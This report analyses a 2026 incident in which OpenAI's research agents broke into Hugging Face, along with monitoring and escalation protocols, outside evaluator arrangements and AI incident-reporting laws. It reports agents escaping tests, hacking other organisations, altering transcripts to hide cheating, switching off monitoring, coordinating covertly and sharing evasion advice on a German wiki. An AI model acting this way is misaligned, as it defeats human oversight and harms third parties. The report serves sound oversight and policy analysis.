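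A model's written reasoning may not explain what it does, so the remark about "peers" may not be evidence of normalisation of deviance. OpenAI was also not routinely monitoring the reasoning of agents in research tests, so even if an agent wrote "someone should tell OpenAI", people would probably have read it in the log only after the attack.

The finding has limits because METR and Redwood spent six days on a narrow part of the incident and relied on AI agents that sometimes missed evidence. Agents had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the reviewers examined, to hide how they had obtained answers. The reviewers could have missed one report to a human, though they are unlikely to have missed many. Companies would still be unwise to count on agents to report each other.

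### Would the new monitoring have helped?

OpenAI now uses AI models to read its agents' reasoning and actions and to alert staff when something looks wrong. OpenAI says that if the current version of this monitoring system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

This is plausible because the July agents often wrote openly about cheating in their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty to find. It could also have given staff a clearer warning, since "Agents are planning to break into another company" is harder to dismiss than "unusual network activity".

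But OpenAI made the calculation itself, after it had studied this attack. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's builders had never seen. OpenAI also doesn't report how often the monitor raises false alarms, and a monitor that raised alarms constantly would have caught this attack but been of little practical use.

A bigger problem is that people had already received warnings more than a day ahead. The internal team had about six weeks' notice, the on-call responders had two weeks, and the staff who rebuilt the shared system had six days. A day's notice helps only if the person paged stops the test.

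If a monitor catches 95% of serious incidents and responders stop the test in half of those cases, the company stops 47.5% of serious incidents in time. A perfect monitor would raise this only to 50%. With the original monitor, responders who stopped the test in 90% of the cases it caught would raise it to about 86%.

Later events have given more reason for caution. In September, according to The New York Times, OpenAI revealed that its latest model had got through new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review found earlier cases that had gone undetected. According to California's complaint, as reported by the Associated Press, OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, so monitoring could not be relied on to raise a warning. But OpenAI responded to the September breach by pausing training of its most advanced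 models, a far stronger reaction than the one in June. Its leaders, at least, seem to have become more willing to act on a warning.

### OpenAI's new escalation protocol

In the August report, OpenAI also promises to change how staff respond to alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitor detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts will page someone at any hour. If the teams that receive the page can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

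An hour would have been fast enough in July, when more than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the start of the break-in. But the 30-minute notification is a goal, and the 30 minutes start when the monitor detects the behaviour, which could be long after it began. In August, OpenAI was still extending the monitoring to all work in which models use tools.

The rule about pausing is probably the best part of the protocol. It requires OpenAI's staff to stop unless they can show that an alert is false, whereas Columbia's engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. A responder who isn't sure therefore no longer has to persuade someone on a deadline.

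It might still have failed on 27 June, because "false alarm" is ambiguous. The tool had correctly detected what the agents were doing, but responders could have called the alert false because the agents were taking part in a hacking test. OpenAI plans to deal with this by listing the behaviour that staff must escalate, with a response for each level of severity. The planned list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which would cover what the responders saw. OpenAI was still writing the list in August. By November, it had told the Associated Press that its steps since July included creating a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

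False alarms could gradually weaken the rule. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 runs a day and the monitor wrongly flags one run in 10,000. Staff would get ten false alarms a day and, at 30 minutes each, spend five hours on them. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, staff would need 50 hours a day, and tests would keep stopping for no reason. Staff may then start declaring alarms false after a quick look, which would put the company back where it was in June.

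The protocol will also say who can pause work or isolate a system, and who must approve a restart. The restart approval matters because of what happened on 7 July. Whoever approves a restart should have to explain why the agents misbehaved as well as how the company has repaired the damage, but OpenAI has not said it will require this.

The new protocol probably wouldn't cover the two emails, because it is meant for misbehaviour that an employee or an automated monitor has detected. The employees who wrote to executives were complaining that nobody was looking for misbehaviour properly, so they had no incident to report. The report doesn't set a deadline for answering such complaints or for telling the board about them.

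### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Other companies besides OpenAI have lost control of their agents. According to The New York Times, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all revealed that their most advanced systems escaped from tests and attacked other computers without the companies' knowledge.

Anthropic's case allows the closest comparison. On 30 July, the company announced that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). More than three months may have passed between the first break-in and the announcement. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, so the news about Hugging Face may have prompted Anthropic to search its records or to publish something it had already found. The dates alone are not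 enough to tell which explanation is right. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

The comparison with Google and Meta is limited because the New York Times doesn't say when their incidents happened, when their staff found out, or why the companies went public. NPR says that Meta, like Anthropic, found that its systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, which suggests that Meta discovered the problem itself.

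If these companies really did not know at the time that their agents had got out, their problem was detection, and the obvious remedy is better monitoring. OpenAI had the same problem during the attack on Hugging Face, but its worst failure was not using what its staff had already noticed about the agents' behaviour in May and June.

The number of known incidents is a poor way to rank the companies. OpenAI has the most, and NPR reports that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, cites NBC News and says that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had made 27 public. OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself, and most may have been much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. It has also spent months going through old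 records under pressure from a state investigation. A company that has searched less thoroughly could have a shorter list and agents that are just as hard to contain.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety record, told The New York Times that the trouble was in some sense specific to OpenAI, because of poor security and careless training, but that other companies were not much better. Testing whether it was specific to OpenAI would require searching the other companies' records as thoroughly as OpenAI has searched its own, to see whether their staff had also seen the early signs.

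## What can outside evaluators see and publish?

The public learned in August 2026 what some OpenAI staff had noticed in May and June. An outside evaluator inside the company might have shortened that delay. Suppose an evaluator visits the invented company, where the monitor misses half of all split commands. She could learn this from the tester's notes, if the company shares them, or by asking how the company had checked the monitor, or the tester might mention it in conversation. If not, she could test the monitor on split commands herself. Whether the public then hears about it depends largely on the agreement she signed before her visit.

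Early agreements gave the public little assurance of learning what outside evaluators found. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did some early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under nondisclosure agreements. It later asked people not to call this work an audit, because it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

By October 2025, METR could publish more, but sometimes only with permission. OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain one of its models, gpt-oss-120b, to make it dangerous, and METR (2025) reviewed the methods. Its 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and the Safety Advisory Group, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. An evaluator can therefore improve a company's decision without being free to tell the public about it.

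### Reviewing the developer's own argument

That same month, Anthropic published a risk report with two reviews, one by Anthropic staff and one by METR. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, hide a backdoor in code or poison its successors' training data.

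According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, and some test data. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its own conclusion would depend on, and followed up in writing and in calls with staff. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. At the invented company, either question might have revealed the tester's note. But METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of them.

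Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether any cut affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the cuts justified on balance, since most of the missing details would have helped competitors more than the public. METR persuaded Anthropic, though, to say more about how it had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two of its models.

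An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 problems with the report, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant, and some of the 12 were new. Anthropic had corrected many of the others, so the review improved the report before anyone outside read it. But the public can't see what most of the corrected problems were. The RobotCorp team kept its abandoned assumptions on record for this reason, and reviewers could do the same with corrected problems.

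Reviewers who start from a developer's argument are also likely to consider only the risks it raises. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought the model might act on bad "instincts" without stating them in its written reasoning. METR could make that objection because the report discussed hidden reasoning at length. A danger that the report's writers hadn't considered would have been harder to notice. If the invented company's safety case doesn't mention split commands, a reviewer could check every claim in it and still miss the problem.

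For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. But a report can also leave out evidence without any redactions, and readers could then easily assume that it is complete. In one such case, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that there were no specific redactions to judge, but that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including a survey about how its models were used internally. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published that evidence.

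### The Frontier Risk Report

METR went further in 2026 by choosing its own question. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and the model's raw written reasoning. The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast AI was improving. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some companies also privately reported incidents. METR combined this material with its own tests and public sources.

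METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies reviewed their unpublished information and decided what METR could disclose. Until a company had approved something, it could leave the project for any reason without METR telling the public.

Finally, METR wrote the public report, which came out in May. The companies had no right to approve it, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

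The silent exit is the most worrying of these terms. Suppose one in four AI developers has a serious weakness, and half of those drop out after reading their private reports while all the others stay. Only about one in seven of the remaining developers would then have a serious weakness (12.5/87.5), and the industry would look safer than it is. There is no sign that this happened, since four of the biggest developers stayed to the end, but the arrangement was designed so that readers wouldn't know if a fifth had left.

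In the redaction summary statement that opens the report, METR says that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is useful because METR saw the removed material and is vouching for the rest. But METR acknowledges that it judged importance subjectively, and it let companies remove some interesting details that supported its main claims without disclosing the cuts. The statement also covers only METR's conclusions. For example, removing a monitor's miss rate might not have affected the conclusion about whether agents could survive a shutdown, but a regulator might still have wanted to know the rate.

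METR also says that it left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It says it depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to resist.

Leaving out a weak claim is good practice in any report, if flattering claims must meet the same standard. The public loses more when a report avoids comparing companies. A customer or regulator would like to know which company watches its agents least carefully, and METR was better placed than almost anyone to tell them. But the companies might not have taken part if they had expected to be ranked. METR stands by its conclusions, but says future assessments need clearer rules about what companies must disclose to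 the evaluator and to the public.

It also wants to repeat such assessments periodically instead of waiting for each new model's release. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage.

### Six days at OpenAI

After that attack, OpenAI let three outsiders examine what its agents had done. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for their analysis.

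OpenAI had planned for the evaluators to visit for two days at the end of July. After they questioned in a private report how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. They pointed out gaps in the data in a second report, and OpenAI gave them another two days and a fuller set of transcripts. On the last visit they learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. If they had had only the original two days, they might have published the mistake.

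Accounts differ on which dates the outside evaluators examined. Forlini (2026) reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the scope as 26 June to 13 July. They explain in a footnote that OpenAI set the longer period, but virtually all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later, and they discussed the earlier activity only briefly.

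A more important limit was the investigation's scope. The investigators could study how the agents communicated, why they joined the attack and how they tampered with their own records, but not OpenAI's investigation process, its planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, and checking it was not their job. So although outsiders spent six days at the company, the public still depends mostly on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew in May and June and whom they told.

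OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other unpublished information. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed only 30 such quotations in public, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on wording to describe each cut. If they couldn't agree on how to describe an important one, a redaction summary statement at the top of the public report was meant to alert readers. The investigators also adjusted some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

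Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after the next incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They say it did not change their substantive conclusions.

Even with these limits, their report contains evidence missing from OpenAI's. Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents and the agents' messages, some of which its staff had already shown at a security conference. Hugging Face had published an account in July with code and evidence from its own systems. The victim of an attack can be a valuable outside source because it has its own records and doesn't need an invitation from the developer.

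METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for a separate exercise at OpenAI that summer. One researcher from each group spent three weeks testing the company's monitoring of its agents. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

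It was sensible to keep the details of the monitor's weaknesses secret, but that doesn't justify hiding that something was cut. With a sentence such as "OpenAI removed two paragraphs about how alerts are triggered", readers would know that the summary was incomplete, and an attacker would get little help.

### From pledges to contracts

In September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". At the end of the month, both companies and several others signed a White House document agreeing to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) stresses that these steps are voluntary and describes the balance of power between evaluators and companies as lopsided.

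Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, though it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

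The companies were worried about trade secrets, which is reasonable. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in August. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But some of the proposed precautions could make evaluators less effective. One was to have company employees observe the evaluators as they worked, and a tester with bad news about the monitor would probably say less in front of a colleague.

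Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced later in October, is the closest to what the two chief executives promised. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, so employees know they may mention weaknesses.

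Customer data, legally privileged documents and details of the models' architecture remain off limits. Access to architectural details could matter because METR used such details in the Frontier Risk Report to judge how much to rely on a model's written reasoning. Access to privileged documents could also matter if a company's lawyers investigate an accident.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs permission to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for Faculty's work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded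 evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said the evaluators would receive some of the same internal resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms of each agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

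| Evaluator | What it will assess | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed |
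| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing what happens inside the models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

These projects are useful, but they give evaluators much less access than an employee has. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which staff they speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of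 the article's criticism. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

Apollo's terms show how a known limitation might go unpublished. Suppose the tester with the split commands works at OpenAI and is not on the list of approved contacts. If she approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, so the company will know she came forward. Apollo can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. These publication rules protect OpenAI from rumours and give readers some warning when evidence is missing, but they do little to protect the tester.

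OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak.

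thezvi also notes that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator could therefore find a serious flaw in a model without finding out whether someone at OpenAI had already reported it.

### Should companies have to let evaluators in?

Voluntary access has produced candid material. The four companies in METR's pilot shared the raw reasoning of their best internal models. OpenAI brought in outsiders during its own investigation and twice gave them more time and data when they said they needed it. A company forced to let the same people in might have handed over only what the law required and had its lawyers answer the questions.

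But a company's goodwill is least reliable when the findings are bad. The company can decline to take part, narrow the scope, or choose a friendlier evaluator next time. METR and the investigators at OpenAI have both acknowledged softening some decisions to preserve the relationship. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, because the evaluator would no longer need the company's favour to return.

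The main argument against compulsory disclosure is that employees may write less down if outsiders can demand to see it. Suppose employees know of 100 weaknesses. Under a voluntary arrangement, they record 80, and the company shows evaluators 60% of those, or 48. If disclosure is compulsory, evaluators see everything on record, so they learn more only if employees still record more than 48. If employees recorded just 40, evaluators would see less than before, and the company's own leaders would have only half as many records.

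These figures are invented and don't settle the question on their own. The weaknesses that a company withholds from evaluators it invites are probably among the most embarrassing, but so are the ones that nervous employees would stop writing down if access were compulsory. Compulsory access therefore works best alongside a duty to keep records and protection for the people who keep them.

Some of the problems with voluntary access could be fixed without a law. METR could announce the participants at the start of its next assessment. Some companies might then refuse to join, but readers would know if a participant left. Evaluators could also refuse any contract that stops them from revealing that a redaction exists. METR and Redwood accepted such a term at OpenAI in the summer, and said they expected greater transparency in future.

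## What must AI companies tell governments, and when?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the biggest AI developers to report certain dangers, so developers have less choice about what they tell governments than about which evaluators they let in. These laws deal mainly with harm that has already happened. They impose looser duties, or none, for a weakness that hasn't hurt anyone yet, such as the invented company's monitor that misses split commands.

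### The four laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the American laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 reuse most of its definitions. All three apply to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

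These are the main rules for reporting an incident.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
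| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Is it public? | No | No, but anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | No, but anonymised yearly summaries from 2028 | No, but anonymised yearly summaries from 2029 |
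| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Takes effect | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

The American laws also give developers only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

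The penalties vary widely. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, gives the European maximum as 3% of turnover or €15 million. For a company with sales of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. The Illinois fines, as listed by Carahsoft, a technology reseller, match those in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. In California and New York, the attorney general can seek these penalties only from large developers, so smaller developers must report incidents but don't face these penalties if they fail to.

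Article 55 of the EU AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, doesn't specify how many days companies have to report incidents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives the limits as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Those numbers come from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act.

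The American deadlines start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can also begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't easily gain time by leaving its investigation unfinished. Illinois uses the same test. Unlike the rule for pacemaker manufacturers, none of these provisions specifies whose knowledge counts, so an AI developer could argue that it learned of an incident only when the news reached a manager.

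### What counts as an incident?

The three American laws recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

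Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* includes major property damage in its description of loss of control, but the statute mentions only death and bodily injury for loss of control.

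There is no sign that the attack on Hugging Face injured anyone or did a billion dollars of damage, so only the fourth kind of reportable incident could apply. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and had not asked the agents to deceive their developer. One could therefore reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the attack to California. OpenAI could reply that agents who steal the answers to a test haven't shown a materially higher risk of killing 50 people.

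Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". They may cover the fourth kind of incident, but a company's lawyers could easily argue that they don't.

New York nearly adopted a broader reporting rule than California's. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the original bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it extended reporting to incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That could have included near misses. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law, and its maximum fines are a tenth of those in the original bill.

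The EU also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Under that definition, a company that finds a flaw in its monitor before anyone exploits it has no serious incident to report.

### Weaknesses before they do harm

In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers should also report near misses, dangerous abilities and failures of their own review procedures. They pointed out that existing databases of AI incidents focus on tangible harm from systems already in use. The four laws cover part of this proposal.

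In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt and the model is never offered for sale. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. New York and Illinois have copied this duty, but there the state must approve any other schedule.

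This could bring a known limitation to an official's attention early, but only if the company includes it. The head of safety who wrote "effective" for the board could write the same word in the summary. She could also leave out the monitor if the company had never considered whether split commands could lead to a catastrophe, because a developer only has to summarise the assessments it makes. Its published framework must, however, explain how it assesses the risk of models getting around oversight.

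Even a candid summary could arrive too late. OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' messages and internet access by 26 May 2026, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. If summaries are due every 91 days, and the due date is equally likely to fall on any day in that cycle, there is about a 50% chance that one would have been due in those 46 days. There is about a 15% chance that one would have been due in the two weeks between the alert of 27 June and the attack.

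The American laws also require a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe each redaction and the reason for it as far as those concerns allow. Readers would then at least know that something was missing, which the summer's agreement between OpenAI and its outside testers didn't guarantee.

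Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception is fair to people who make honest mistakes, but it gives more protection to an executive who never heard about the split commands than to one who did. Some of the managers Chernov and colleagues described would see that as another reason not to ask.

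The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to asking companies to disclose known limitations. Companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office a report on each model by about the time they put it on the market. In the report, they must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. An agent splitting its commands would be a good example. They must also update the report when they have reason to believe their justification has been undermined, so if a test goes badly a month later, they should report it without waiting for the next model.

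### Audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone further than the other two states by requiring audits. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. It is unclear whether a joint business group like the one Accenture has with Anthropic would count as a financial interest.

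Under the Illinois Act, auditors check whether the developer has obeyed the Act's transparency rules, which include following its own safety framework. They also assess its internal controls in detail, and must cover whether the senior staff in charge have enough power to do the job. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a broader task, in which auditors examine the risks of models and the protections against them.

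Such an audit might help reveal lost warnings. If the invented company's framework promised that the board would see every serious test result, an auditor could ask for the results and the board papers and find that the papers left out the split commands. But if the framework promised only "appropriate oversight", the auditor would have little to check the evidence against. Companies will therefore find it easier to pass an audit if they promise less.

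The auditor may see unredacted versions of the developer's published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

### The nuclear rule

Part 21 of the US nuclear regulations requires a firm to report a defect in an important component if the defect could create a substantial safety hazard, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes these reports. A director or responsible officer who knowingly and consciously fails to notify the Commission can be penalized personally, whereas California's penalties for failing to report an incident fall on the company.

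AI law could use this trigger but would need a faster timetable. The 60-day evaluation period, starting on 26 May, would have ended on 25 July, almost two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. If the evaluation were limited to 14 days and the rule's other deadlines stayed the same, officials would have heard by 18 June.

Defects are also harder to define in AI safeguards than in nuclear components. An engineer can check a weld against the component's specification. Nobody expects a monitor to catch every attack, so a company would first have to say how well its safeguards need to work, perhaps in a safety case. If the invented company had claimed that its monitor catches at least 90% of each kind of attack, the result for split commands would plainly be a defect. Its lawyers could dispute that if the company had claimed only that the monitor is "effective".

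### Does Article 55 cover a model that nobody can buy?

The Next Web notes that a company's duties under EU law begin when it places a model on the market, so they might not cover the experimental model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

This narrow reading has good support. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market, according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company with an unreleased model could argue that the law deliberately exempts the work in its laboratory.

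The broad reading starts from the word "development" in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. It would be odd to require this and then ignore what happens during development. But the next paragraph, which contains the duty to report incidents, doesn't mention development, and the word might refer only to models that a company later sells.

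A second argument is that a model used only inside a company may still count as being on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) discusses Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act. Under this recital, a model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. The exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights doesn't cover models with systemic risk. So if OpenAI gave its engineers a coding assistant based on a powerful unreleased model, the EU might treat the model as being on the market even though no customer could use it.

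A hacking test doesn't fit that description well, because OpenAI was measuring what the model could do, not putting a system into service. The European Commission's *General FAQ* mentions internal processes that affect the rights of people in the EU. An attack on real companies might affect those rights, but calling the attack one of OpenAI's internal processes would be a stretch.

The simplest argument for a duty to report may be that some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU, Article 55 could cover the attack on either reading. OpenAI would then have to tell the AI Office about it even if the experimental model was exempt.

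The narrow reading seems stronger for experimental models in tests, and the broad one for models that a company's staff use in ordinary work. If so, Europe's rules have a gap for experimental models in tests, which is unfortunate because companies sometimes run these tests with safeguards switched off. The American laws don't have this gap, since they cover any sufficiently large model that a developer has trained, but they require reporting only after a much worse outcome. Neither approach clearly covered the attack on Hugging Face.

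### The German wiki

OpenAI did report another incident to the European Commission. For about two months in 2026, its agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German website about programming, as a message board. According to Nolan, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, reported finding more than 15,000 edits by agents sharing advice on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page.

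The agents stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but this did not fully address the allegation about executives.

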